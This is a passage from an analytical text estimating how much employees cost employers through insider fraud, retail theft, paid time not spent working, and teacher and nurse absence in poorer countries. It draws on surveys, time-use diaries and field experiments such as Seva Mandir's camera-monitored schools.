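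The 1.6% figure is probably too high even under the assumptions used to calculate it. A company suffers the 25% drop once, but the calculation counts it for every year of the fraud, and the 241 securities frauds in the data lasted nearly two years on average. Counting the drop once would lower the figure to about 1.2%. Both figures are shares of market value, so they can't be treated as shares of revenue. For a company worth $10 billion, 1.6% is $160 million, which would be 4% of revenue if its revenue were $4 billion but 0.8% if it were $20 billion.

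### Fraud by insiders alone

None of these methods isolates what insiders take as a share of revenue, so any estimate requires assumptions. The best starting point is the known loss at US public companies, 1.07% of revenue, because it comes from the companies' own figures. The survey doesn't split that loss between insiders and outsiders, but if insiders account for a quarter to a half of it, which is a guess, their known fraud comes to 0.27% to 0.53% of revenue.

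Most fraud probably goes undetected. Multiplying by the Andersen study's range of 2.2 to 4.1 to account for this gives a total of about 0.6% to 2.2%. A second method starts with the respondents' own estimates of all fraud, which range from 2% to 4% depending on their job. Assigning the same quarter to a half of that to insiders gives 0.5% to 2%. The two results aren't independent, since they use the same survey and the same guess about the insiders' share, but a range of roughly 0.5% to 2% of revenue seems defensible.

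The lower half of that range may be more likely. The Andersen ratio counts cases rather than dollars, and if small thefts are easier to hide than large ones, the undetected share of the money is smaller than the undetected share of cases. The companies in the survey may also have had more known fraud than most. But small firms could lose more than public companies because they have fewer controls. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2014 that fewer than a fifth of small organizations had a fraud hotline, compared with two-thirds of larger ones.

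Dealing with a fraud also costs money, but not enough to change the range much. *The Real Cost of Staff Fraud* (2013), a British study from the Centre for Counter Fraud Studies, found that these costs added 14% to the initial loss across all cases. They added 117% in cases under £100,000, so they matter more to a small firm that catches someone stealing a small amount.

Insiders could still take 5% of revenue at some organizations, but an average that high seems unlikely. Even if insiders committed half of all known fraud at US public companies, about nine of every ten dollars they took would have to go undetected for the average to reach 5%. With the range of 0.5% to 2%, the wholesaler would lose $25,000 to $100,000 a year, rather than the $250,000 it would lose at 5%.

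## How much retail stock do employees steal?

The estimate that insider fraud costs 0.5% to 2% of revenue depends on a guess about how much of the known loss insiders cause. Retailers seem better placed to measure theft, because they can count their goods and compare the count with their books. They call the gap shrinkage and usually report it as a share of sales.

### What a stock count can show

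A retailer works out how much stock it should have and subtracts what it finds:

book stock = opening stock + goods bought − goods sold

shrinkage = book stock − counted stock

Suppose the wholesaler starts the year with stock that cost her $750,000. She buys another $3.5 million worth and sells goods that cost her $3.5 million, so her books still show $750,000 at the end of the year. Her staff count only $722,000 of stock. The missing $28,000 is 0.56% of her $5 million revenue.

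She could also value the missing goods at the $40,000 customers would have paid, which would make her shrinkage 0.8%. Beck (2016), a study for an American retail trade association, notes that most surveys ask for selling prices, although some retailers use cost prices or a mix of the two.

She can't tell from the count who took the goods. Her driver stole $19,000 worth, but she knows only that $28,000 worth is missing. A customer may have pocketed some taps, a supplier may have delivered too few, or a storeman may have thrown out a cracked basin without recording it. Some items may have disappeared almost a year before the count. Careless stockkeeping also adds to the gap. In Retail Dive's *The biggest culprit in shrink is in the store*, the consultant Brand Elverston says that stores with messier back rooms have higher shrinkage.

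A stock count also misses some employee theft. If a cashier records a sale and later takes the money from the till, the stock still matches the books.

Retailers don't agree on which losses count as shrinkage. Beck describes two food retailers, one that counted only unexplained losses and another that also counted recorded waste and damage, which more than doubled the rate.

### The estimate of 0.46% of sales

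Companies don't share data on stolen goods (Michigan Public, 2024), so people who want a national figure usually turn to a survey by the National Retail Federation (NRF), the main US retail trade group. The last edition to give a shrinkage rate was the *2023 Retail Security Survey* (NRF, 2023), which covers fiscal 2022. The NRF and a research partner emailed questions to senior loss prevention and security executives. Their answers covered 177 retail brands, which together made 22% of US retail sales.

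Shrinkage averaged 1.6% of sales, with a median of 1.4%. The average had stayed between 1.3% and 1.6% since fiscal 2016, but companies differed widely. In fiscal 2022, 17% of them reported a rate below 0.5%, and 13% reported 3% or more.

On average, respondents attributed 29% of their shrinkage to employees, including employees who worked with outsiders. Employee theft would therefore be

0.29 × 1.6% = 0.46% of sales,

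or 46 cents for every $100 sold. Using the median rate instead gives 0.41%.

Multiplying average shrinkage by the average employee share can overstate employee theft if retailers with high shrinkage attribute a smaller share of it to employees. Suppose one retailer loses 2.4% of sales and attributes 20% of that to employees, while another loses 0.8% and attributes 38% to them. Their average shrinkage is 1.6% and their average employee share is 29%, as in the survey. Multiplying those averages gives employee theft of 0.46% of sales, but it is 0.48% at the first retailer and 0.30% at the second, an average of 0.39%.

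The survey also leaves out some losses. 78% of respondents left e-commerce losses out of their shrinkage figures, and 57% left out losses in the supply chain, where warehouse staff and drivers have many opportunities to steal. NRF concludes that the true loss is probably much higher. However, the survey values goods at selling prices, which overstates what retailers paid for them.

### Why the 29% is a guess

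The 1.6% comes largely from counting stock, but Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, argues in Security Management's *Redefining Loss* that breakdowns by cause, like the 29%, measure "what respondents think the causes of shrinkage might be". NRF let respondents put losses under "unknown", but on average they did so for only 6% of their shrinkage, which is remarkably little given that retailers mostly discover these losses when they find stock missing.

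Other surveys have attributed quite different shares of shrinkage to employees. Fortune (2015) reported that the Global Retail Theft Barometer, an industry study, put the share at 43% in the US and 28% worldwide. If shrinkage is 1.6% of sales, a 43% share would put employee theft at 0.69% of sales rather than 0.46%. A real change over time could explain some of the gap between the two surveys, but nobody can check this with stock counts.

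Survey results also depend on which companies respond. Beck discusses a 2016 British survey that ranked cash theft by staff above shoplifting as a cause of loss, which no other published survey had done. Its sample included many fast-food and leisure companies, such as Pizza Hut and a bingo chain, which have more cash to steal than merchandise.

Beck instead proposes counting each loss whose cause is known and leaving the rest unexplained. After interviewing 100 executives at ten large US retailers and consulting European companies, he listed 31 types of known loss, from employee theft to spoiled food. His list excludes ordinary costs of doing business, such as discounts, although he found that managers often treat a loss as a cost once they have budgeted for it.

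Under his rules, a retailer records employee theft only when there is plausible evidence of it, values the stolen goods at cost, and leaves out any it recovers and can still sell. It then subtracts this amount from its unexplained loss. If the wholesaler's driver admitted to stealing and selling $5,000 worth of taps, the wholesaler would record $5,000 as employee theft and the remaining $23,000 as unexplained.

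These records would be more reliable than a manager's guess, but they wouldn't give the total amount employees steal. In this example, $14,000 of the driver's thefts would still be recorded as unexplained. Beck accepts this limit and advises retailers not to divide up the unexplained loss.

### The case for publishing estimates

Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told Retail Dive that the NRF figures were valuable benchmarks for researchers, policymakers and companies. A retailer with shrinkage of 3% can learn from them that most others report less, even if nobody knows who took the goods.

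Police records are a poor measure of store theft because many thefts go unreported. In a 2026 survey by the National Retail Federation (NRF), 63% of retailers said they reported fewer than half of store thefts to the police. In the University of Florida's *As holiday shopping season nears, UF experts warn retail theft is growing*, Read Hayes, who directs the research council that worked with NRF, argues that surveys of retailers don't match public reports of falling theft.

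These are good arguments for asking retailers about their total losses and the thefts they know about, but they don't make estimates of the employees' share of unexplained losses any more accurate. The total is also uncertain, because the companies that reply may not represent the industry. Elverston told Retail Dive that some major retailers skipped the questions about shrinkage because they didn't make those numbers public.

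### The end of NRF's shrinkage reports

In April 2023, NRF published a separate report claiming that organized retail crime accounted for nearly half of $94.5 billion in shrinkage. It withdrew the claim in December, after Retail Dive found mistakes in the data.

*Retail group forced to correct 'inaccurate' report* (D'Innocenzio, 2023) explains how the error arose. In 2021, the president of a coalition of retailers and police told the US Senate that organized crime cost retailers $45 billion a year. An analyst at K2, the firm that wrote the report with NRF, compared that figure with the shrinkage total from NRF's survey. NRF couldn't confirm where the coalition got its $45 billion, but NRF's 2016 survey had reported the same figure as the total for all shrinkage. Someone may have mistaken the value of all missing goods for the value of those stolen by organized gangs. The claim was also hard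 to reconcile with NRF's 2023 survey, in which retailers attributed only 36% of shrinkage to all outside thieves.

NRF stopped publishing shrinkage rates in 2024, as Retail Brew reported that October in *NRF pulls shrink report as it ‘reevaluates’ tools for tracking theft* (2024). NRF told Retail Dive that a broad study of shrinkage no longer captured the industry's main challenges, and that it would report on theft and violence instead.

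The newer reports track changes in incidents. According to the National Retail Federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026), shoplifting incidents fell by 12.4% between 2024 and 2025. The survey also covered other theft by outsiders, fraud and violence, and 66 companies with $1.7 trillion in sales responded. But NRF did not estimate what theft or fraud cost those companies, as Retail Dive (2026) noted, so the report can't be used to update the 0.46% figure.

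### A newer figure that may not be new

Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026) attributes $26 billion of $90 billion in shrinkage to employee theft. That is 29%, the same share as in NRF's 2023 survey. Appriss sells loss-prevention software and sponsored the NRF survey.

| Cause of shrinkage | NRF, fiscal 2022 | Appriss, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Employee theft | 29% | 29% |
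| Theft by outsiders | 36% | 10% (organized crime only) |
| Errors and process failures | 27% | 34% |
| Returns | No separate category | 20% |
| Unknown | 6% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | No separate category |

Appriss probably reused the old 29%, though it doesn't say so. Its sources are a survey of shoppers, its clients' transactions and published industry data, including NRF figures from 2022 onward. It doesn't mention asking retailers what caused their shrinkage. However, Appriss's other shares differ from NRF's, so it didn't copy the whole breakdown, and it could have reached 29% independently from its clients' data.

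The $90 billion total may also have been calculated from the old rate. According to NRF's 2026 release, the $1.7 trillion in sales is 31.6% of the industry's total, which implies total retail sales of about $5.4 trillion. Ninety billion dollars is 1.7% of that, close to NRF's old 1.6%. NRF's total for 2022 was $112.1 billion, but that was based on retail sales of about $7 trillion, so it probably used a broader definition of retail. The drop from $112.1 billion to $90 billion is therefore poor evidence that shrinkage fell, and the matching 29% is poor evidence that NRF's respondents guessed correctly.

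### What caught employees had taken

Retailers also have records of employees they caught. Jack L. Hayes International, a loss prevention consultancy, surveys large retail companies for these records. Security Management's *Hello Sweetheart* reports that the surveyed companies caught 44,834 dishonest employees in 2022, and that the average case was worth $1,137. NRF's survey for the same year found an average loss of $2,180 per internal theft investigation.

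The two surveys covered different companies and may also have measured different things. In the Hayes results for 2021, which Security Magazine published, the average case value is the money recovered divided by the number of employees caught. If an employee stole $5,000 and the company recovered $1,000, the case would add only $1,000 to the total.

These cases account for a tiny share of sales. In the Hayes survey for 2018, 20 retailers with combined sales of more than $330 billion caught about 28,000 employees. At an average of $1,361 each, that comes to $38 million, or about 0.01% of sales. The NRF survey's estimate is about 40 times as high.

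The difference could mean that retailers miss nearly all employee theft, or that managers blame employees for far too much of the missing stock. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what share of thieves retailers catch and how much the others take. Suppose a retailer catches 100 employees who took $1,000 each. If the others take the same amount, employees steal $1 million in total if the retailer catches one thief in ten, and $5 million if it catches one in 50.

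But uncaught thieves probably don't take the same amount as those who are caught. Employers rarely pursue minor thefts, so the people they catch may have stolen more than most. However, the most skillful thieves may take even more and never appear in the records.

The 0.46% estimate does imply a lot of theft per person. At a retailer with the wholesaler's revenue of $250,000 per employee, it comes to $1,150 per employee each year. If a third of staff steal, as in Clark and Hollinger's survey, the average thief would have to take about $3,450 a year. That is more than the average loss in the cases NRF's respondents investigated, and many of the employees counted in that third had only misused a staff discount or taken something small.

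A few employees who steal very large amounts could make up the difference. The wholesaler's driver takes $19,000 a year by himself, or 0.38% of her revenue. But unless such thieves are fairly common in retail, employees probably steal less than 0.46% of sales.

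## How much paid time is not spent working?

Nobody can count paid hours that go unworked the way a retailer counts items missing from a shelf. The strongest national evidence on how employees use their working time comes from asking them in detail what they did the day before.

### What time diaries show

In the American Time Use Survey, each respondent gives a diary of one full day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., saying what they were mainly doing at each moment and where they were. The survey's staff sort the answers into more than 400 activities. *Unemployment and Effort at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2019) uses the 35,548 diaries from 2003 to 2012 in which an employee spent time at the workplace, and divides that time into work and everything else.

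The average employee was at the workplace for about 8 hours and 20 minutes and spent 34 minutes of it, or 6.9%, not working. Eating took up more than half of the 34 minutes, leisure and exercise took up about 11, and cleaning and other activities took up the rest.

The survey counts only the main activity, so an employee who eats a sandwich while answering email is counted as working, as is one who eats as part of the job. In 2006 and 2007 the survey also covered eating while doing something else. In those years, 41% of employees did this at work, for an average of about two hours a day, and all of that time counts as work. Lunch at a café across the street isn't counted at all, because the employee has left the workplace.

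People recall yesterday better than last month, and they have little reason to lie in a diary their employer won't see. But Burda and colleagues warn that respondents may forget short interruptions, such as a few minutes on social media, so 34 minutes probably understates the total time not spent working.

A third of the employees reported no non-work, and the others averaged slightly more than 50 minutes. Each person described only one day, so the share who never loaf may be smaller than a third.

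About 1% of respondents said they had done no work during their entire time at the workplace. Each counts as 100% non-work, so together they add about one percentage point to the 6.9% average. Burda and colleagues can't tell whether these people misunderstood the diary or really did nothing. Some may have dropped in on a day off, since the shortest stay in the data lasted about a minute.

### Loafing when jobs are scarce

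High unemployment could raise or lower the amount of paid time not spent working. Losing a job is worse when other jobs are hard to find, so employees have more reason to keep busy. But firms also have less work for them to do, and may keep underused staff through a slump rather than hire and train new people later.

Burda and colleagues found signs of both when they compared diaries from states and months with different unemployment rates. On average, 66% of employees reported some non-work, and this share fell by about 6 percentage points between the lowest unemployment rate in the data (2.1%) and the highest (14.4%). Those who reported some spent an average of 10% of their day on it, and that figure rose by about 2 points over the same range.

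The second result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone loafed for longer. Suppose one employee normally loafs for 10 minutes a day and another for 60, an average of 35. If the first stops because she fears for her job, the average among those who still loaf rises to 60, although nobody is loafing more than before. *Who Shirks at Work?* (Giménez-Nadal, Molina and Velilla, 2026) explains the finding this way.

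That explanation doesn't fully account for the main estimate. Even if the people who stopped loafing had barely loafed before, their absence would raise the average among the remaining loafers by only about 1 point. But when Burda and colleagues excluded people who had done no work all day, the rise shrank to about 1.1 points, and this effect could explain most of that. The evidence that fewer people loaf when jobs are scarce is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the remaining loafers loaf more is weaker.

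### Later diaries

Giménez-Nadal and colleagues used diaries from 2003 to 2024, covering 47,699 workers aged 21 to 60. Women averaged 25 minutes of non-work a day, including meals, and men averaged 28. The amounts cluster around 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, which suggests that workers take breaks of a fixed length or that they round when reporting from memory.

The share of workers who reported any non-work fell from about 60% to about 50% over the period. At least some of this fall may come from the method, which counts non-work only at the workplace but doesn't seem to exclude people who didn't go there on the diary day. Someone who worked entirely at home would then count as having done no non-work. According to Fortune's *How Americans spend their time* (2025), 33% of employed people worked from home on the days they worked in 2024, up from 24% in 2019. That shift could lower the share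 reporting non-work by about five points, half of the fall, even if nobody changed their habits.

Leisure on the job also became less frequent in Britain, where the decline is harder to attribute to remote work. *Trends in effort at work in the UK* (Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla, 2024) found the decline over four decades of diaries, especially in jobs made up of routine tasks.

Another count of the American diaries gives a slightly higher figure than Burda and colleagues' 6.9%. The World Economic Forum's *Here are all the ways Americans admit to wasting time at work* (2018) reports that people spent 92.3% of their time at work from 2013 to 2017 doing their job, which leaves 7.7%. But they spent 22% of that remainder on a different job from the one they were being paid for at the time. That is a real loss to the employer paying for the time, as it was for the wholesaler whose sales representatives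 ran a side business. If work on any job counts as work, as it does for Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, the figure falls to about 6%.

Diary-based estimates of paid time not spent working range from about 30 minutes a day to more than an hour, depending on how it is defined. The most useful part for measuring employees' self-interest is the non-working time that isn't spent eating, which came to about 16 minutes in Burda and colleagues' data.

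### Private internet use

Much larger figures circulate for cyberloafing, the personal use of the internet or digital devices during paid working time (Giménez-Nadal and colleagues take their definition from Lim 2002). Popular claims put it at two or three hours a day, or say that 60% to 80% of internet use at work is personal.

Two hours would be 24% of the average day at the workplace. People record only about 11 minutes of leisure and exercise in total in their diaries, so if both figures are right, they leave out nearly 110 minutes a day. If all the missing time were two-minute glances at a phone, they would be glancing about 55 times a day, or once every nine minutes. Some office workers may well check their phones that often, but it seems far too often for an average that includes nurses, drivers and cashiers.

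The 60% to 80% claim is easier to believe because it is about the share of internet use that is personal, not the share of working time. If an employee is online for only one hour of the working day, and 60% to 80% of that is personal, she spends 36 to 48 minutes on private use, or 7% to 10% of her day. If a warehouse worker goes online for ten minutes, all of it personal, his share is 100%, but his employer loses at most 2% of his day. Reading these percentages as shares of working time would wrongly suggest that both employees hardly work.

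Computer logs would catch the short visits that people forget, but a news site can stay open in a browser tab all afternoon while an employee works on a spreadsheet. An employer's log also doesn't cover what she does on her own phone. A good estimate would need to check logs against what the same people were doing.

In polls on time-wasting, a few minutes a day can also add up to a large annual total. Workplace Journal's *Time-wasting at work gains equivalent of three weeks' holiday, research finds* describes a poll for Haypp, an online seller of nicotine pouches, and reports that smokers and vapers take five to ten minutes a day away from work, "adding up to 39.1 hours annually", or an extra week's holiday. Reaching 39.1 hours takes the full ten minutes on about 235 working days. At five minutes a day, the total would be under 20 hours. Even 39.1 hours is only about 2% of a 2,000-hour working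 year, and Haypp has an interest in making smoking breaks look like a large loss because it sells an alternative to smoking.

### Working from home

The diaries have also been used to claim that people who work from home work much less. GlobeSt's *Reports of greater office work ethic may have been premature* (2023) quotes a Barron's article which said that Americans working full time from home "put in 2.5 hours fewer a day" than those at the office, and which gave this as a sign that Americans were getting lazier.

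A less dramatic explanation, based on official figures for the following year, may be that some people who work at home also work at their workplace on the same day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 35% of employed people did some or all of their work at home on days they worked in 2023, for an average of 5.1 hours, and 73% did some or all of it at their workplace, for an average of 7.9 hours. These percentages add up to 108%, so at least 8% of workers did both on the same day. A manager who spends eight hours at the office and answers email for an hour after dinner belongs to both groups, and her one hour lowers the average for home.

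If exactly 8% of workers fit that description, removing them from the home group leaves 27% of workers, who must have averaged about 6.3 hours to give the published average of 5.1 for the whole group. The gap between home and workplace would then shrink from 2.8 hours to 1.6. The remaining gap may reflect shorter contracts or different jobs as well as loafing, and the averages don't show how much each contributes.

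Breaks are also harder to interpret at home. In the Haypp poll, more than a quarter of respondents said they cooked dinner during work hours. One of them might make up the time by finishing a report that evening, while another might simply stop early and work less than the employer paid for. A diary that lists an hour of cooking doesn't show which hours the employer was paying for.

### Idle time that employers cause

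Some employees stop working because they have nothing to do. *The downside of downtime* (Brodsky and Amabile, 2018) studied this involuntary idle time, when people can't do their normal tasks because, for example, no customers have come in or a manager has planned the work badly. In its national survey, 78.1% of employees had idle time and 21.7% had it every day (University of Texas at Austin, *The downside to downtime at work*, 2017). Idle time occurred in every occupational category.

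Brodsky and Amabile estimate that American employers pay roughly $100 billion a year in wages for idle time. That would be a little over 1% of US wages and salaries, which totaled somewhat more than $8 trillion a year at the time. Whether this money is wasted depends on the job. An assistant in an empty shop is still there for the next customer, but if a warehouse crew waits every morning because someone booked the delivery for noon, the firm gets nothing for their time.

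A time diary doesn't distinguish a shop assistant who reads a magazine in an empty shop from one who reads it while customers wait, so part of the 16 minutes of non-work outside meals must be time when there was no work to do. The self-employed provide some evidence of this, because they have no employer to cheat. Burda and colleagues found that as unemployment rose, non-work rose about five times as steeply among the self-employed as among employees. The most likely reason is that customers were scarce, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on 3,347 diaries.

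Time recorded as work can also include idle time. Brodsky and Amabile found that people slow down when they expect to have nothing to do after a task. If a packer has two hours of orders and three hours left in her shift, she may spread the orders over all three, and her diary would show three hours of work. She chose to slow down, but giving her less idle time would fix the problem better than watching her more closely.

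### From minutes to payroll cost

The wholesaler can convert the diary figures into money by applying them to her 40,000 paid hours, which cost $25 each. With every kind of non-work included, the yearly cost is

40,000 × 0.0688 × $25 = $68,800.

| What counts as lost time | Share of time at work | Hours a year | Payroll cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-work | 6.88% | 2,752 | $68,800 |
| All non-work except eating | 3.16% | 1,264 | $31,600 |
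| Leisure and exercise only | 2.21% | 884 | $22,100 |

There is a good case for leaving out meals, which more than halves the cost. Burda and colleagues measured all time at the workplace, paid or unpaid, and many employers don't pay for lunch. Those that do have usually agreed to it.

Even $31,600 probably overstates what her firm loses in output, because packers who chat for 15 minutes may still send out every order by the end of the day.

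Breaks can also make the remaining hours more productive. If a 16-minute break in an eight-hour shift lets a packer work 4% faster for the rest of it, she packs slightly more than she would have without stopping. In the diaries, the share of time that employees spend not working rises with each further hour beyond about six at the workplace, and Burda and colleagues suggest boredom or fatigue as possible reasons. A 1990 study by Hamermesh, cited by Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, concluded that getting rid of all non-work would be counterproductive for firms. *Effects of Idle Time on Well-Being* summarizes research by Schweisfurth and Greul (2023), who found that idle time made employees more creative if they stayed at the workplace.

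Self-employed people offer a rough idea of how much non-work is worthwhile, since they bear the full loss from it. In Burda and colleagues' data, 41% of them reported some non-work, compared with 66% of employees, and Hamermesh found that they spent about half as much time on it as employees did. If employees would also take half as much non-work in a business of their own, only the other half of their current non-work is a loss caused by their interests differing from their employer's. Excluding meals, that half is about 1.6% of paid time.

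This estimate could be too low, because people forget short visits to their phones. If we add a guess of ten minutes a day for those and count all 16 minutes of other non-work as loafing, the total rises to about 5%. Losing 1.6% to 5% of paid time would cost the wholesaler $16,000 to $50,000 a year in wages. Slow or careless work would add to this loss, since people who work slowly still record that time as work in their diaries.

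## How often are public teachers and health workers absent in poorer countries?

The estimate that employees loaf for 1.6% to 5% of their paid time covers only people who came to work, because the American diaries it is based on leave out anyone who was absent. Absence is a much bigger problem in the government schools and clinics of many poorer countries, where researchers have measured it by visiting to check who is there.

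### What unannounced visits find

Attendance registers are an unreliable measure of absence. The head teachers who keep them may be covering for colleagues or themselves, and they know that inspectors will rarely check. An unannounced visit instead sends an observer during working hours with a list of the staff who should be there, and the observer looks for each of them. The absence rate is the share the observer can't find.

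One visit per school gives a good average but shows little about individuals. If observers find 25 of 100 teachers missing, every teacher might be skipping one day in four, or 25 of them might never come. Repeated visits can distinguish these cases. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports on village schools in Rajasthan, India, where observers checked attendance monthly. Over 25 checks in schools with ordinary supervision, every teacher was absent at least once, but some missed far more days than others, and almost a quarter were absent more than half the time.

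The best-known international comparison, *Missing in Action* (Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues, 2006), used surprise visits to measure absence at primary schools and health facilities in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average, about 19% of teachers and 35% of health workers were absent. Teacher absence ranged from 11% in Peru to 27% in Uganda, and health worker absence from 25% in Peru to 40% in India. By comparison, the research center J-PAL reports that only 5% of teachers in New York State are absent. It also reports that a doubling of a country's GDP was associated with a fall of 8 percentage points in teacher absence, but only 3.8 points in health worker absence.

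A later study, *The fiscal cost of weak governance* (Muralidharan, Das and colleagues, 2017), followed schools in 1,297 Indian villages and found 23.6% of teachers absent during visits. Over the previous decade, absence had fallen only modestly, even though public investment had substantially improved the schools' resources.

These rates understate the lost teaching because a teacher can be at school without teaching. In *Missing in Action*, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent, and only about half were teaching when the observers arrived. *Enrollment without Learning* (Bold, Filmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore measured absence from the classroom as well as from school, in seven countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It found that 44% of teachers were absent from the classroom, and about half of those were elsewhere at the school. According to *What do teachers know and do?*, a related paper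 based on surveys in seven African countries, students received about two hours and 50 minutes of teaching a day, just over half of the scheduled time.

### Leave, official duties and unexplained absence

Colleagues who are asked why someone is absent may not know, or may want to protect the person. A health survey in Udaipur, a poor rural district of Rajasthan, looked for nurses in the surrounding area as well as at their posts. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that observers visited each facility weekly for more than a year in 2002–2003 and found the smallest health posts closed 56% of the time. The nurse was on duty nearby in only 12% of those cases, so official work in the area explained about 7 of the 56 percentage points. The other 49 would still include sick days and approved leave.

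A later, more detailed attendance log from the same district covers nurses on yearly contracts in February 2006, when time clocks recorded their attendance and officials could cut their pay for absence.

| What the log recorded | Share of monitored days |
|---|---|
| Present all day | About 50% |
| Present for half the day | About 5% |
| Excused for official work or a holiday | About 17% |
| On casual leave | 5% |
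| Time clock not working | About 3% |
| Absent without an accepted reason | Almost 20% |

The log records the nurses as absent on about 42% of days, excluding days when the clock was broken, but absent without an accepted reason on only 20%. The true rate of shirking is probably between the two, because nurses reported their own excuses and some of the official work turned out the next year to be doubtful.

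Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that unauthorized teacher absence in India costs the government about $1.5 billion a year in salaries. The estimate excludes authorized absence and the value of the lessons that children miss.

Muralidharan and colleagues also compared inspection with hiring as ways to get more teachers into classrooms. A school with 300 students and ten teachers has 30 students per teacher on paper, but about 39 per teacher present if 23.6% of the teachers are absent. Hiring lowers the second ratio less than expected because absence tended to rise when schools had more teachers per student. Absence tended to fall when inspectors came more often. From this, they estimate that more frequent inspection could be over ten times as cost-effective as hiring. Their data are observational, so inspections may partly have gone to schools that were improving anyway, but inspection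 could still be more cost-effective even if its true advantage were much smaller.

### Pay and distance

Employers may be partly to blame for the remaining absences. A teacher who earns very little, or whose salary arrives months late, may need to work as a day laborer or tend his fields to feed his family. Another may live so far from the school that she misses a day whenever the bus doesn't come. The employer loses work to these absences, as it does to a slowdown over withheld overtime, but both are weak evidence of selfishness.

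The evidence supports distance as an explanation for teacher absence better than it supports low pay. *Teacher Absence in India* (Kremer, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2005) found less absence at schools closer to a paved road and at schools with better facilities. Head teachers, older teachers and more educated teachers earned more than their colleagues but were absent more often. Teachers on short contracts earned much less than regular teachers and were absent about as often.

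These comparisons make it unlikely that raising salaries alone would solve the problem, but they don't prove that pay is irrelevant. Head teachers, for example, have more official business away from school, and senior staff may have less to fear from an inspector. The comparisons also don't show what happens when pay arrives late.

### Paying teachers by the photograph

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan tested a different change, making pay depend on attendance. They worked with Seva Mandir, a nongovernmental organization that ran about 150 small village schools around Udaipur. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent. In August 2003, observers found 44% of the teachers absent, even though Seva Mandir regularly scolded the worst offenders and threatened to dismiss them.

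The next month, Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on the picture. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers who reached ten days in a month then earned

monthly pay = Rs 500 + Rs 50 × (days counted − 10).

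Teachers who worked fewer than ten days in a month still received Rs 500. Teachers at 56 comparison schools kept a flat salary of Rs 1,000 a month, about $23 at the time.

Over the next 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. The improvement didn't depend on higher average pay. Teachers in the camera schools worked about 17 days a month and were credited with about three more for holidays and training. For those 20 days, the formula paid Rs 1,000, the same as the flat salary. But they usually lost Rs 50 for each day they missed, while teachers in the comparison schools lost nothing.

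Seva Mandir could also use the cameras to see who was absent, so fear of a scolding, rather than money, could have produced the result. Duflo and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. Suppose a teacher has been ill and has attended only five days, with five working days left in the month. Even if he attends all five, he will reach only ten and earn Rs 500, the same as if he stayed home. On the first of the next month the count starts again, and each day he attends can bring him closer to a bonus.

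Teachers in this position did become more likely to work as soon as the new month began. Those who had passed ten days, and so were already earning Rs 50 a day, did not. Both groups were monitored by camera before and after the month ended, so monitoring alone does not easily explain this pattern. Judging by a model fitted to the daily records, the money alone could account for the whole difference between camera and comparison schools.

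A teacher could still cheat by taking the first photograph, going home and coming back for the second. Unannounced visits caught teachers doing something like this in about 4% of the 1,337 cases with both a visit and camera data. Teachers also didn't respond to the cameras by sitting idle in class, since those in camera schools were as likely to be teaching when their school was open as those in comparison schools.

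Children in the camera schools had more days of lessons, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. After two and a half years, they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a regular primary school, which required passing a test.

The gain in attendance lasted, but it shrank to about half its original size. Observers who returned for a year in 2006–2007 found teachers present 72% of the time in camera schools and 61% in the others. It is uncertain whether a government could copy the scheme, since Seva Mandir's teachers worked on yearly contracts and had little power to resist it. In many countries, government teachers have enough political power to block stricter attendance rules.

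### The time clocks that stopped working

Seva Mandir soon tried something similar with government nurses, by agreement with the Udaipur authorities. At 16 randomly chosen health posts with two nurses, it spent three days a week monitoring the nurse on a yearly contract. At 33 posts with a single nurse, it monitored her on Mondays, when the district had ordered all nurses to stay at their posts. Other posts served as controls.

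The nurse had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked, password-protected time clock. Seva Mandir collected the registers and sent monthly reports to the health administration, which set the penalties. A nurse absent on more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence. If she was absent that often in a second month, she would face suspension.

The scheme worked well at first. From May to October 2006, unannounced visits on Mondays found 59% of monitored single nurses at their posts, compared with 30% of unmonitored ones. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% for both groups. Monitoring improved attendance among contract nurses for longer, but this effect had also disappeared by the middle of 2007. By then, both monitored and unmonitored nurses were absent more than 60% of the time.

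The official records showed no matching rise in unauthorized absence. Nurses recorded more "exempt days", when they were supposedly doing other official work, and more days when the clock was broken. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would break them. A nurse with a broken clock didn't have to stamp until she got a new one, and she could delay that by being away when the repairer came.

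Only the nurses' supervisors at larger health centers could approve exempt days. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief health officer graphs showing that exempt days were increasing, but the increase continued. The supervisors refused to share their own lists of exempt days. The number of official meetings hadn't risen, and most of the new exemptions were for surveys, immunization and other fieldwork that nobody could check.

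Banerjee and colleagues argue that health officials undermined the scheme to escape pressure from the nurses. The head of the district had proposed it, so the officials would have found it hard to refuse. Canceling it openly would have been embarrassing, because it only asked nurses to come to work half the time. By granting exemptions, the officials could formally follow the rules and give the head of the district no grounds to discipline anyone.

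The two experiments point to different obstacles. In the camera schools, a modest financial incentive was enough to show that absence can be halved. The nurses also responded to an incentive, at least while officials enforced it, so the later failure can't be explained by nurses being unwilling or unable to come to work. Their supervisors also had their own interests, and enforcing the rules caused them trouble with their staff and brought them little in return.

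### Who pays for the absence

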